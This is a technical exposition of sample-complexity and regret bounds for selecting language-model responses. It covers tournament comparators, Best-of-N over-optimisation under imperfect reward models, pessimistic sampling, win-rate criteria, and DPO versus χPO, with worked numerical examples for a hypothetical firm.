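In the example with a single exceptional question, the one-line answer can beat the full answer on at most one question. If F marks a question where the full answer wins and O marks one where the one-line answer wins, the possible patterns on three questions are FFF, OFF, FOF and FFO. A line joins FFF to each of the other three, but no lines join those three to each other, because any two of them differ on two questions. If the full answer won on the first two questions, the pattern must be FFF or FFO, and an arrow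 from FFO to FFF makes the learner pick the full answer on the third. When all arrows point to FFF, the method reproduces the rule that solved this example, to choose the full answer unless the data show otherwise.

We can count the method's errors by hiding the winner of each of the n + 1 pairs in turn and predicting it from the other n. The method errs on a hidden pair exactly when the line for that pair has an arrow leading away from the true pattern, so its total number of mistakes is the number of arrows that leave the true pattern. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that when the VC dimension is d, the arrows can be chosen so that at most d leave each pattern. Alon and colleagues extended this to partial classes by admitting only patterns without ties.

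The training pairs and the new pair all come independently from the same distribution, so the new pair is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. The learner's average probability of error is therefore at most

d / (n + 1).

### From a low average to a reliable comparator

That average is taken over all the training sets the learner might receive. The definition of learnability is stricter and requires success on all but a fraction δ of them. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) showed that the method can have a low average error and still fail badly on some training sets.

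The main example from Aden-Ali and colleagues has the same graph as the example with F and O. Suppose customers ask 2n different questions equally often, the full answer wins on all of them, and the training data cover n of them. In each graph, one arrow may lead away from the all-F pattern without breaking the limit of d = 1. They use an error-correcting code to place these arrows so that the mistakes fall on the same few training sets. On at least one training set in 2n + 1, the learner is then wrong about every question it has not seen, which is half of all the questions. With n = 1,000, the error rate is 50% about once in 2,000 repetitions.

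In this example, pointing all arrows at the all-F pattern avoids the trouble. For classes in general, Hanneke and colleagues follow Alon and colleagues and add two further steps, boosting and sample compression. Boosting starts from rules that are only moderately accurate. *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially-Robust PAC Learnability* (2022) describes the version for partial classes, where each rule comes from a one-inclusion graph and an error rate of one third is good enough. With standard constants, it works as follows for d of at least 1:

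1. Draw 3d − 1 of the n comparisons and build a one-inclusion rule from these alone. On average such a rule errs on at most a third of the n comparisons, so some draw does at least that well.
2. Give more weight to the comparisons that the rule gets wrong, and repeat the first step with the new weights.
3. Let all the rules vote. After slightly more than 18 · ln n rounds, the majority is right on every one of the n comparisons.

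Fitting the training data perfectly proves little by itself, since a lookup table does that too. But the vote depends on only a small part of the data. For d = 2 and a million comparisons, 249 rounds with 5 comparisons each use at most 1,245 of them. The other 998,755 or more serve as a test set, on which the vote makes no mistakes. This is an instance of sample compression, in which a few examples are enough to reconstruct a rule that fits all of them. According to *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (2015), the original boosting algorithms of Schapire and Freund already compressed m examples to roughly d log m.

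The test isn't quite fair, because the program chose the 1,245 comparisons after looking at all the data. The proof allows for this by counting the possible choices. There are at most n^s ways to choose s comparisons out of n. For any one choice fixed in advance, a vote with an error rate above η is right on all the other n − s comparisons with probability at most e^(−η(n − s)). Multiplying the two and setting the product equal to δ gives

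η = (s · ln n + ln(1/δ)) / (n − s).

Since s grows like d · ln n, this bound shrinks like d · ln² n / n. With a million comparisons, d = 2 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 1.7%, while the bound on the average error was two in a million.

Most of that loss is avoidable. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence*, train a one-inclusion rule on the first t comparisons for every t from n/4 to n − 1, and then combine the rules. The rule trained on t comparisons has an average error of about d/t. These errors add up to about 1.4d from n/4 onwards, whereas a sum that started at t = 1 would grow like d · ln n. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rules' average error is at most 4.82 · (d + ln(2/δ))/n. A majority vote errs only where at least half of the voters do, which at most doubles the error to

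9.64 · (d + ln(2/δ)) / n.

For the same million comparisons, this is about 70 in a million. It is also optimal for partial classes up to a constant factor, which answers a question from Alon and colleagues. Hanneke and colleagues don't cite this result, and their bound contains the squared logarithm. The 2023 method could replace boosting and compression in their proof without changing the rest.

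### From accurate pairs to accurate slates

Slates without a good response use up half of the error allowance, which leaves ε/2 for the tournament. A slate of k responses contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Any two responses in a new slate have the same distribution as a training pair, so every pair has the same probability η of being a mixed pair that the comparator gets wrong. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). It is therefore enough that

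k(k − 1)/2 · η ≤ ε/2, or η ≤ ε / (k(k − 1)).

The firm has γ = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and k = 15, which gives 105 pairs, so η can be at most 0.1/210, or about 0.00048. This means the comparator can pick the wrong winner in at most one of every 2,100 random pairs. Only 32% of random pairs are mixed, so the limit is one error in about 670 mixed pairs.

The comparator's error over all pairs, ties included, shrinks roughly like d/m, so the number of training prompts has to grow like d/η. With the confidence term, the result of Hanneke and colleagues is that

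m = Õ((k²/ε) · (d + log(1/δ)))

training slates are enough. The tilde means that the formula leaves out powers of logarithms of d, k and 1/ε. Putting in the smallest slate size that coverage allows, k = (1/γ) · ln(2/ε), gives

m = Õ((1/(γ²ε)) · (d + log(1/δ))).

Halving γ doubles the length of the slate and quadruples the bound on m. Cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raises k²/ε from 2,250 to 72,900, a factor of 32 rather than 10, because the slate also has to grow from 15 to 27.

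Suppose the firm uses the class with two features, repair steps and politeness, for which d is at most 2, and sets δ = 0.01. The preprint's full expression, including the squared logarithm, comes to about 157,000 times an unspecified constant. With the 2023 comparator the constant is known, and 9.64 · 2,100 · (2 + ln 200) is about 148,000 judged pairs, about 47,000 of them mixed, whereas the firm had planned to judge responses to a few thousand questions.

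If the firm only wants the error to be at most 10% on average over training sets, 4,200 judged pairs are enough, by the bound d/(n + 1). Much of the difference between 4,200 and 148,000 comes from proving the result with 99% confidence. Some of it may come from loose constants, so 148,000 pairs are enough but probably far more than necessary.

### Why more candidates need a better comparator

Sampling more responses makes it likelier that the slate contains a good one, but it also adds comparisons that the comparator can get wrong. Suppose the firm has trained a comparator with η = 0.00048 and then doubles the slate from 15 responses to 30. The chance that every response is bad falls from 3.5% to 0.1%, but the number of pairs rises from 105 to 435, which raises the bound on the chance of a wrong comparison from 5% to 21%. The bound on the total error therefore rises from 8.5% to 21%. A flawed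 reward model causes the same problem in Best-of-N.

The union bound overstates the risk because it counts any wrong comparison as a failure. A slate of 150 from the firm's model has about 30 good responses, so a bad one can reach the top only if at least 15 comparisons are wrong. With η = 0.00048, the 11,175 pairs produce about 5.3 mistakes on average. By Markov's inequality, the chance of 15 or more is at most 35%, while the union bound exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. Mistakes also tend to cluster, since a bad response that looks convincing may beat several good ones.

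If the firm knows that γ is at least 0.2, its program can also ignore every response after the fifteenth and keep the guarantee for 15 responses. The factor k² therefore matters only up to the slate size that coverage requires.

### A lower bound from unseen preferences

To show that learning requires many examples when d is large, Hanneke and colleagues construct a case in which old judgements provide almost no information about new slates. They take d pairs of responses that R shatters and toss a fair coin to choose the winner of each. Because R shatters the pairs, it contains a reward function for every possible combination of winners. Each prompt is drawn with probability proportional to its number of pairs, and the reference policy chooses uniformly among the responses in that prompt's pairs. One response in each pair is good, so the policy succeeds half the time on every prompt and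 γ is ½.

The m training slates contain mk responses, so they reveal the winners of at most mk pairs. A response in a new slate comes from one of those pairs with probability at most mk/d, so the chance that at least one of the k responses does is at most mk²/d. If d is at least 4mk², that chance is at most ¼.

So with probability at least ¾, every response in the new slate belongs to a pair whose winner the training data didn't reveal. In that case, whichever response the learner picks is bad with probability ½, so the learner's average error is at least ¾ · ½ = 3/8.

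This average runs over the coin tosses as well as the training sets, so some fixed set of winners has an average error of at least 3/8 too. Let P be the probability of a training set that leaves the learner with an error of at least 1/8. On those training sets the error is at most 1, and on the others it is below 1/8, so

3/8 ≤ P + (1 − P)/8,

which gives P ≥ 2/7. In this case, the learner therefore has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 2/7.

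If d is infinite, R shatters 4mk² pairs for every m and k. For any finite number m of judged slates the firm buys, its learner fails to reach ε = 1/16 with δ = ¼ for some combination of reward function, prompt distribution and reference policy. This combination can differ with m, but learning is still ruled out because the definition requires a single m₀ that covers all cases.

### The gap between the two bounds

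With 15 responses per slate, 4k² is 900, so the lower bound rules out values of m up to d/900. The upper bound is on the order of 2,250 · d before constants and logarithms, which is about two million times larger. For d = 400, d/900 is less than 1, so the lower bound doesn't rule out learning from a single slate.

Part of the gap is easy to close. The lower bound is weak because several shattered pairs may share a prompt, and one judged slate can then reveal the winners of up to k pairs. In many classes, including the threshold example with n features, the shattered pairs can all have different prompts. Each training slate then reveals at most one winner, and the same argument rules out every m up to d/4.

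A standard construction from PAC learning makes the lower bound depend on ε as well. One prompt has probability 1 − 8ε, for ε up to 1/8, and the other d − 1 prompts share the remaining 8ε equally. If m is at most (d − 1)/(16ε), the training slates contain on average at most (d − 1)/2 of the rare prompts, so at least half of them stay unseen on average. The learner guesses on the unseen prompts, and its average error is at least 8ε · ½ · ½ = 2ε. Since the rare prompts contribute at most 8ε to the error, the error is at least ε with probability 1/7 or more. Any δ below 1/7 therefore requires more than (d − 1)/(16ε) slates.

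The table gives the bounds for k = 15, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, except in the first row, which is for an error of 1/8. Of the last two rows, one uses the one-inclusion method for the average, and the other uses the 2023 comparator for 99% confidence.

| Number of training prompts | Formula | d = 2 | d = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few, for any reward class | d/900 | below 1 | below 1 |
| Too few, if the shattered pairs have different prompts | (d − 1)/1.6 | below 1 | 249 |
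| Enough on average | 2,100 · d | 4,200 | 840,000 |
| Enough with 99% confidence | 20,244 · (d + 5.3) | 148,000 | 8.2 million |

When the shattered pairs have different prompts, the example counts in the second and third rows both grow in proportion to d/ε for a fixed slate size. Apart from a constant, they differ by a factor of k(k − 1), which comes from requiring every pair in the slate to be right.

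For some reward classes that factor is unnecessary. Suppose the firm writes down 1,000 candidate standards and its staff judge whole slates. The program picks any standard that agrees with the staff on every response in every training slate. A standard that would judge more than a fraction ε/2 of new slates differently from r* survives m training slates with probability at most e^(−εm/2). Adding this up over all 1,000 standards, the survivors are all accurate with probability 1 − δ once

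m ≥ (2/ε) · ln(|R|/δ).

For the firm, this is 231 slates, or 3,465 judgements of single responses. The alignment dimension of such a class can be as high as 9, in which case the tournament's guarantee requires about 290,000 judged pairs. The guarantee requires more data because the tournament learns from isolated pairs but must get all 105 pairs in a slate right together, whereas the program learns from whole slates.

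Nobody has shown whether a method of this kind can remove the factor k² for every class with finite d, and the best dependence on k remains open. Hanneke and colleagues name finding the optimal dependence on γ, ε and δ as the natural next problem.

### The cost of computation

These bounds apply to the number of judgements, not to computing time. The proof doesn't provide an efficient algorithm, and the obvious implementation is very slow when d is large. Each round of boosting needs a graph of the patterns R can produce on 3d pairs. Because the alignment dimension is d, R can't produce all 2^(3d) patterns. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, it can produce at most as many as there are ways to pick d or fewer of the 3d pairs. This limit is 22 patterns for d = 2, but a 331-digit number for d = 400. The program must also determine which patterns R can produce. With weighted features this is a linear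 programming problem, which computers solve quickly, but for a class of neural networks it may be intractable.

The program has to repeat some of this work for every customer because the finished comparator isn't an explicit rule. In the example with a million comparisons, a slate of 15 requires 105 predictions from each of 249 one-inclusion rules, or about 26,000 in total. A knockout tournament would reduce the total to about 3,500.

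Daskalakis and Golowich (2024), in *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle*, found a way to avoid listing the patterns. Their algorithm learns about the class only by asking, yes or no, whether any rule in it fits a given list of labelled examples. To choose between two candidate patterns, it starts from each in turn and flips labels at random until no rule in the class fits the result. It then favours the pattern that took more flips to reach that point. A single choice is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, but boosting combines many of them into an accurate prediction.

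Before this result, no algorithm for partial classes was known to be efficient in this sense, even with an oracle that returns a fitting rule instead of a yes or a no. The number of questions is polynomial in the number of examples, but the number of examples grows like d³ instead of d, which for d = 400 means 160,000 times as many. Daskalakis and Golowich leave open whether learning from yes-or-no answers requires extra examples. Their result also assumes the answers are available, so it doesn't help with a reward class for which even the yes-or-no question is intractable.

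With its two features, the firm needs none of this. It can use linear programming to find weights consistent with all the mixed pairs in its data, then rank new responses by their weighted scores. This is ordinary ERM over complete linear rules, whose VC dimension is at most 2, so the classical bounds apply with an extra logarithm.

### How far to trust the proofs

Hanneke and colleagues submitted the first version of the preprint on 18 August 2026 and the third on 27 August. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for the bounds and proofs as well as the writing, so its work may affect the theorems. The framework Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua published in October doesn't narrow the gap because it measures a different quantity, the number of requirements a learner must sample.

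A reader can check most of the argument by hand. The tournament, the union bound and the lower bound each take less than a page and use only elementary probability. The one deep ingredient is the learner for partial classes, which Alon and colleagues published at a refereed conference in 2021. Aden-Ali and colleagues proved a stronger bound by a different method in 2023. The third version still contains at least one slip, the stated error of "at least ½" in the second example against learning the reward first, but neither theorem uses that example.

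## What a supplied reward estimate buys, and what its errors cost

Suppose the firm doesn't pay for judgements but instead obtains a reward model r̂ that another company has trained, along with a figure for its average error. Huang and colleagues ask how good a response any algorithm can pick from the reference policy's samples in this situation, when its only information about quality is r̂ and a limit on r̂'s error.

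Rewards in their framework can take any value from 0 to a maximum R_max, so a response can be partly good. The error of r̂ on a prompt x, written ε_RM²(x), is again its average squared error over responses from π_ref. Regret is how far the algorithm's average true reward falls below that of a comparison policy π*. The algorithm draws N responses and receives each one's score and its probability under π_ref. The guarantees hold separately for each prompt, so they require no assumption about which prompts customers send.

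### A limit for every algorithm

A reward estimate can have a small average error and still be badly wrong about a rare response. Suppose π_ref chooses evenly among 100 responses and r̂ gives each a score of 0.2, but the true reward is 0.2 for 99 of them and 0.7 for the other. The mean squared error is 0.5²/100 = 0.0025, so the typical error ε_RM is only 0.05. Because the scores are identical, they can't be used to identify the best response. Any algorithm using only these scores returns at least one of the responses with probability at most 1%, and if that response is the best one, the algorithm's regret is at least 0.495.

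The policy that always returns the best response has a concentrability coefficient C of 100, and √(C · ε_RM²) is 0.5, almost exactly the regret in the example. Huang and colleagues prove that this holds in general, up to a constant. For any algorithm and any C from 16 up to the largest value a policy can have, there are a true reward, an estimate with the stated error and a comparison policy with coefficient at most C for which

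regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε_RM²).

The proof starts from an r̂ that scores every response 0, and adds true reward wherever π* puts more probability than the algorithm does. The added reward is proportional to the difference between the two probabilities divided by π_ref(y|x), which concentrates it on rare responses, where errors add little to the average error. An algorithm could try to avoid this loss by moving far from π_ref itself, but then the proof uses π_ref as the comparison policy, and the algorithm does worse than ordinary sampling from π_ref.

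More computation doesn't help, because the missing information is about r* and further samples from π_ref come with the same flawed scores.

### Why Best-of-N gets worse with too many samples

Best-of-N can only return a response that is among its N draws, so it returns any given response at most N times as often as π_ref does. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error of r̂ on the responses it returns is therefore at most √(N · ε_RM²). This is the cost of sampling more. The benefit is a better chance of drawing something as good as π*'s responses. Up to a constant, Huang and colleagues bound the regret of Best-of-N by

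R_max · C · log(R_max/ε_RM) / N + √(N · ε_RM²).

The first term falls as N grows and the second rises. The best N is on the order of (R_max · C/ε_RM)^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. With that N, the guaranteed regret shrinks like ε_RM^(2/3), whereas the general limit shrinks like ε_RM. Reducing the reward model's error by a factor of 1,000 would therefore reduce the limit by the same factor, but Best-of-N's guaranteed regret by a factor of only 100.

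Huang and colleagues show that this isn't just a weakness of the proof by constructing an infinite list of responses in which the i-th has probability 3/4^i under π_ref and about 1/2^i under π*. The ratio of π* to π_ref doubles with each response. Matching π* requires an N large enough to find the rare responses, and at that N the errors in the reward estimate have already built up.

The problem disappears when the uniform coefficient C_∞ is small, because the first term becomes R_max · e^(−N/C_∞). Best-of-N then reaches the general limit, up to a logarithmic factor, with N only slightly larger than C_∞. For the firm, C_∞ is 5. With ε_RM = 0.05, and ignoring constants, the sum of the two terms reaches its minimum of 0.24 at about 17 samples. It rises to 0.5 at 100 samples and to 1 at 400, where the bound guarantees nothing.

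To show that the harm is real, Huang and colleagues use only three responses. In the firm's terms, suppose that the model's answers to a question are of three kinds:

| Answer | Probability under π_ref | True reward | Score from r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 79.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Solves the problem | 20% | 1 | 0.92 |
| Polished, but solves half the problem | 0.5% | 0.5 | 1 |

The squared error is again 0.0025. Best-of-N returns the polished answer whenever it draws one. With 10 samples, it falls short of the best possible reward by 0.13 on average, mostly because sometimes all 10 answers are useless. The shortfall drops to 0.06 with 20 samples, then rises to 0.20 with 100, because 39% of sets that size include a polished answer. With 1,000 samples, it is 0.50.

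For each N, the theorem sets the probability of the example's misleading response to 1/(2N). It shows that for every large N, some reward model with a small average error will mislead Best-of-N, but not that every such model does. The firm can't tell from the average error alone at which N the decline begins, and that N may differ between questions.

### Limiting how far selection can go

Best-of-N uses N for two purposes. It determines how many candidates the algorithm sees, and also how strongly the algorithm trusts the top of r̂'s scale. InferenceTimePessimism, the algorithm that Huang and colleagues propose, separates the two. It aims for the policy π that maximises

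average of r̂(x, y) − β · ½ · (C_π − 1),

where C_π is the concentrability coefficient of π itself. This χ² penalty grows with the square of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), so making a rare response very common is expensive even if r̂ rates it highly. The solution multiplies each response's probability by (r̂(x, y) − λ)/β if that is positive and by 0 otherwise, with λ chosen so that the new probabilities sum to 1. The algorithm approximates this policy in three steps:

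1. Draw N responses, score them, and find the λ for which the multipliers average 1.
2. Draw responses from π_ref one at a time, and accept each with a probability proportional to its multiplier. A response with the highest possible score is always accepted.
3. Return the first accepted response, or an ordinary draw if none of the N is accepted.

In the example with three kinds of answer, β = 0.022 gives λ = 0.81. The algorithm rejects every useless answer, accepts 58% of those that solve the problem, and accepts every polished one. Polished answers are so rare that they make up only 4% of what it returns, and the average shortfall is 0.02. These two figures hold however many samples the firm allows, because no answer can become more than about eight times as likely as under π_ref. By contrast, best-of-N with 1,000 samples makes the polished answer almost 200 times as likely.

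The regret of InferenceTimePessimism is at most a constant times

√(C · ε_RM²) + β · C + ε_RM²/β.

Setting β to ε_RM/√C, as in the example, makes all three terms equal, and their total matches the general limit up to a constant. For a fixed β, the bound holds for every sufficiently large N. Performance can still decline as N grows if it starts above the level the bound guarantees, but it can't fall below that level. Choosing the best β requires knowing C and ε_RM, but Best-of-N can't always reach the limit even when both are known.

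The number of samples needed is on the order of R_max/β, or about 45 here before logarithms and constants. The KL penalty used in RLHF instead multiplies probabilities by an exponential of r̂/β. Rejection sampling would then need about e^(R_max/β) draws, which is more than 10^19 for the same β. Huang and colleagues add that in some problems the KL version cannot reach the limit for any β. This result comes from earlier work on χPO, which applies the χ² penalty during training.

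### Results on mathematics and chemistry questions

Huang and colleagues compared the two algorithms on GSM8K (school arithmetic), 512 problems from the harder MATH set, and college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. They generated about 20,000 responses to each prompt and repeatedly drew subsets from them. The table gives results for GSM8K with the smallest of their four reward models, OASST (1.4 billion parameters), and the largest, ARMO-RM. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy relative to a single response from the reference policy, with standard errors of roughly one to two points.

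| Reference policy | OASST, Best-of-8,192 | OASST, InferenceTimePessimism | ARMO-RM, Best-of-8,192 | ARMO-RM, InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

With OASST as the reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 responses was worse than taking one at random. As the number of responses, N, grew, accuracy rose and then fell, while the average OASST score kept rising. InferenceTimePessimism avoided the loss but gained little, since it can't add information that the reward model lacks. With ARMO-RM, Best-of-N did at least as well as InferenceTimePessimism, and clearly better for Mistral-7B. Huang and colleagues found that, on one GSM8K prompt they examined in detail, ARMO-RM's highest score for a wrong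 answer was below its highest score for a right one. On such a prompt, more samples can only help Best-of-N, so pessimism has no benefit.

The comparison gives InferenceTimePessimism an advantage, because it used the best β for each combination while Best-of-N used a fixed N of 8,192. When Huang and colleagues also tuned N, the two methods performed about equally well. They attribute this to the binary rewards in all these tasks, since a well-tuned Best-of-N is, in theory, nearly optimal for such rewards. They expect a larger difference for finer measures of quality, such as whether a whole proof is correct. Their one test without a right-or-wrong answer, on 128 AlpacaEval questions, was too noisy to show a difference between the methods.

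### Win rate instead of average reward

Sriraman and Block question whether average reward is the right target for graded tasks, since nobody observes a numerical reward for an essay or a conversation. They instead measure success by the win rate against π_ref. They measure the error of r̂ by its pairwise error ε_pw, which is how much r̂ and r* disagree on average about how to rank two random responses. A reversed order counts as 1, and a tie under only one of the two functions counts as ½.

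Under these measures, tuned Best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithm. Its regret in win rate is at most a constant times

N · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = N/log(1/ε_pw),

where E_M is the share of π*'s probability that lies above M times π_ref's. Sriraman and Block also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a regret much below the smallest value of M · ε_pw + E_M over all M. The lower bound assumes that no single response has positive probability under π_ref, which is roughly true of long texts.

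This is consistent with the result for average reward. Suppose only the best thousandth of responses to a question have reward 1 and the others have almost none, and r̂ recognises the best hundredth but puts them in random order. Then ε_pw is 0.00005. Best-of-1,000 picks at random from the best hundredth, so it misses the valuable responses 90% of the time. Its average reward is 0.9 lower than that of a policy that always returns a valuable response, but its win rate is less than half a percentage point lower (99.5% against 99.95%). For customers who want the more pleasant of two emails, the win rate seems the better measure. For a researcher who needs a rare correct proof, the win rate barely reflects the failure. With binary rewards the two measures agree up to a factor of two, so the choice between them matters only for graded tasks.

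Best-of-N can still over-optimise under the win rate, since the first term grows with N. Sriraman and Block's remedy is to draw N responses, rank them by r̂ and return one at random from the top N/M. They derive this rule by replacing the χ² penalty with a penalty on E_M. The regret is then at most a constant times

E_M + M · ε_pw + 1/N,

which no longer grows with N. In the example with polished answers, M = 10 and N = 1,000 mean a random choice among the 100 highest scores. About five of those are polished, so the average shortfall is 0.025, close to the result of InferenceTimePessimism. The rule needs no λ and no rejection sampling, but M still has to be chosen. It also has a ceiling. Even with a perfect reward model and no ties, a random choice from the top tenth wins only 95% of the time. Sriraman and Block expect plain Best-of-N to remain the usual method where developers can tune N.

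They also construct cases in which the χ² penalty's win rate is worse than their rule's by an arbitrarily large factor. Many benchmarks measure the win rate against a stronger model, such as GPT-4, instead of π_ref. Their bounds are then multiplied by L, the largest ratio of the opponent's probability of a response to π_ref's. L could be enormous if the opponent writes answers that π_ref almost never produces.

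### From a supplied estimate to raw judgements

The firm that has only judged responses must first produce r̂. Huang and colleagues point out that their guarantees combine with any training procedure that keeps the average of ε_RM² over prompts small. For binary rewards, the calculation is short. The squared error of a rule that outputs 0 or 1 is the fraction of responses it labels wrongly. If the reward class R has VC dimension V, then m judged responses bring that fraction down to about (V + log(1/δ))/m. Under γ-coverage C is at most 1/γ, and averaging the regret over prompts gives a bound of

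√((V + log(1/δ)) / (γm)),

up to a constant. To get the regret down to ε, the firm needs m of the order of (V + log(1/δ))/(γε²). The tournament of Hanneke and colleagues needs about (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²ε). The estimate-first route is thus better in γ and worse in ε, but the main difference is that V has replaced the alignment dimension d.

In the cut-off example, V is 1 and d is 0. Ignoring constants, a regret of 0.1 requires √(5 · ε_RM²) ≤ 0.1, so r̂ may mislabel at most one response in 500. Reaching that accuracy takes about 2,300 judged responses by the earlier calculation for cut-offs, although the firm can choose correctly in this example without any.

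When V is infinite, the bound may never become useful, however many judgements are collected. In the earlier example, the full answer is always good. Suppose a coin toss decides for each question whether the one-line answer is good too. The best estimate for a new question is then 1 for the full answer and ½ for the one-line answer. If π_ref writes each half the time, the squared error is ½ · ¼ = 1/8, and more judgements on other questions can't reduce it. Where the one-line answer is bad, C is 2 and √(C · ε_RM²) is ½. Drawing a single response from π_ref also has a regret of ½ on those questions, so the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement.

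Yet Best-of-N with this r̂ is nearly perfect, because it returns the full answer whenever the slate contains one. The guarantee fails because squared error counts r̂'s uncertainty about whether the one-line answer is acceptable, which doesn't affect the choice. Pairwise error also penalizes r̂ for a harmless difference, scoring two equally good answers differently, so it averages 1/8 across questions, and multiplying by N = 15 gives more than 1.

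For binary rewards, the relevant error is η, as in the tournament. Here η is the probability that a random pair is mixed and r̂ fails to score the good response higher. By the same argument as for the tournament, Best-of-N fails with probability at most (1 − γ)^k + η · k(k − 1)/2. In this example η is 0. If η were known for a supplied estimate, this bound would give the firm a useful guarantee even where V is infinite.

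### Graded rewards and imperfect estimates

The theorem of Hanneke and colleagues gives no guarantee if the customers' true standard is missing from R. The framework with a supplied estimate needs no reward class. Developers can take r̂ from a public source, fit it with the wrong kind of model or derive it from π_ref itself. The guarantee depends on the errors in r̂ only through their average size, so it weakens gradually as the estimate gets worse. If the best available r̂ has a squared error of 0.0025 that further training cannot remove, the firm's regret is at most a constant times √(5 · 0.0025) ≈ 0.11.

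The framework also covers answers that solve part of a problem. It defines regret against the best policy that π_ref's responses allow, so it doesn't require a good response on almost every prompt. Regret is still defined on a question where π_ref never writes a good answer.

The firm also needs judgements to check how often r̂ is wrong. If r̂ outputs 0 or 1, and the firm tests it on about 2,300 fresh responses and finds no mistakes, it can conclude with 99% confidence that r̂ mislabels at most one in 500. This number doesn't depend on V or d, because the firm is testing one fixed function instead of searching a class for it. But the test only limits the average error rate over the firm's usual questions, so r̂ could still be badly wrong on a rare kind of question.

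When rewards are graded, testing the squared error of r̂ requires numerical ratings on the same scale, which comparisons don't provide. Comparisons can provide an estimate of ε_pw if annotators may report ties. Sriraman and Block's guarantees would then apply to the win rate but not to the average reward.

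## Noisy comparisons and graded quality

Hanneke and colleagues' tournament assumes that every response is either good or bad and that staff never pick a bad response over a good one. But an answer that solves half of a customer's problem fits neither label, and competent employees often disagree about which of two decent answers is better. Most theory of preference learning therefore gives each response a graded reward and treats each judgement as random, with odds that depend on the rewards.

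### What a noisy comparison reveals

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better of two responses wins with probability σ(g), where g is the reward gap and σ is the logistic function. When g is small, this probability is close to ½ + g/4. At a gap of 0.1, the better response wins 52.5% of the time, so a single label is almost a coin toss. Halving a small gap roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to identify the better response by majority vote. For 99% confidence, that number is about 20 for a gap of 1, about 85 for a gap of 0.5 and about 2,200 for a gap of 0.1.

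Confusing two nearly equal responses lowers the average reward only slightly, so if the firm can accept an average reward ε below the best, its program may mix up responses that differ by less than ε. It must still separate responses that differ by slightly more, which takes a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε². With error-free labels, the number grew like 1/ε for a fixed slate size.

Noisy comparisons can show how much better one response is than another, whereas error-free labels show only which is better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a share p of annotators prefer y to another response, the reward gap is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about 1 for a 73% majority and 2.2 for a 90% majority. This calculation relies on annotators being inconsistent in the way the model assumes. If their mistakes follow some other curve, the inferred gaps are wrong even when the inferred order is right.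 The model also assumes that annotators choose each of two equally good responses half the time, so it is false for annotators who break ties by length.

Comparisons never determine the overall level of the rewards for a prompt, as in the example where each prompt had its own threshold. Rewards of 2 and 1 for two answers produce the same choices as rewards of −5 and −6, so the rewards for each prompt are known only up to an added constant. That constant doesn't affect the choice between responses to the same prompt, but without it the firm can't use a reward fitted to comparisons alone to tell which customers got worse answers than others.

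### How a policy can stand in for a reward model

RLHF fits a reward model and then looks for the policy π that maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from π_ref. For a single prompt, this second step has an exact solution. Define

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

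r(x, y) = β · log(π_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

Substituting this expression for r into the objective turns it into

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_β).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. So π_β is the best policy.

The expression for r is the identity behind direct preference optimisation (DPO). The term β · log Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it is a constant of the kind that comparisons can't determine, and it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. The probability that staff prefer y to y′ becomes

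σ(β · log(π_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β · log(π_β(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x))),

which contains no reward. DPO takes a class Π of candidate policies and picks the one that makes the recorded choices most probable under this formula. The policy class replaces the reward class, because every policy implies a reward up to the missing constant.

For example, let β be 0.1. A policy that doubles the probability of y and halves that of y′ implies a reward difference of 0.1 · ln 4, or about 0.14, and predicts that 53.5% of staff prefer y. For a reward difference of 1, the policy has to multiply the odds of y against y′ by e^10, or about 22,000. If the inferred difference is a mistake, the policy has moved nearly all its probability to a response that may be bad.

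### Why DPO lacks a guarantee that χPO has

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) changes one line of DPO to prevent this. Its algorithm, χPO, replaces log z with z + log z, where z is the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). This corresponds to penalising the χ²-divergence as well as the KL divergence. At β = 0.1, a χPO policy can express a reward difference of 1 by raising one response's ratio from 1 to about 9 and leaving the other's at 1. InferenceTimePessimism, a later algorithm, uses the same penalty to choose among sampled responses.

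The guarantee compares the learned policy with any comparison policy π* whose concentrability coefficient is C. With n comparisons and a well-chosen β, the average reward of the learned policy falls short of π*'s by at most a constant times

V · e^(2R) · √(C · log(|Π|/δ) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here R is the largest possible reward and V limits the reward differences that policies in Π can imply. Reaching a shortfall of ε therefore takes a number of comparisons on the order of V² · e^(4R) · C · log(|Π|/δ) / ε².

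This bound assumes that staff choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, that both responses in each pair come from π_ref, and that Π contains the policy that is optimal under the combined penalty. With R = 1, V = 2, C = 5, 1,000 candidate policies, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the expression comes to about 1.3 million, before an unspecified constant. The firm has to choose β without knowing C. If it sets β using only n and the other known quantities, C² replaces C in the bound.

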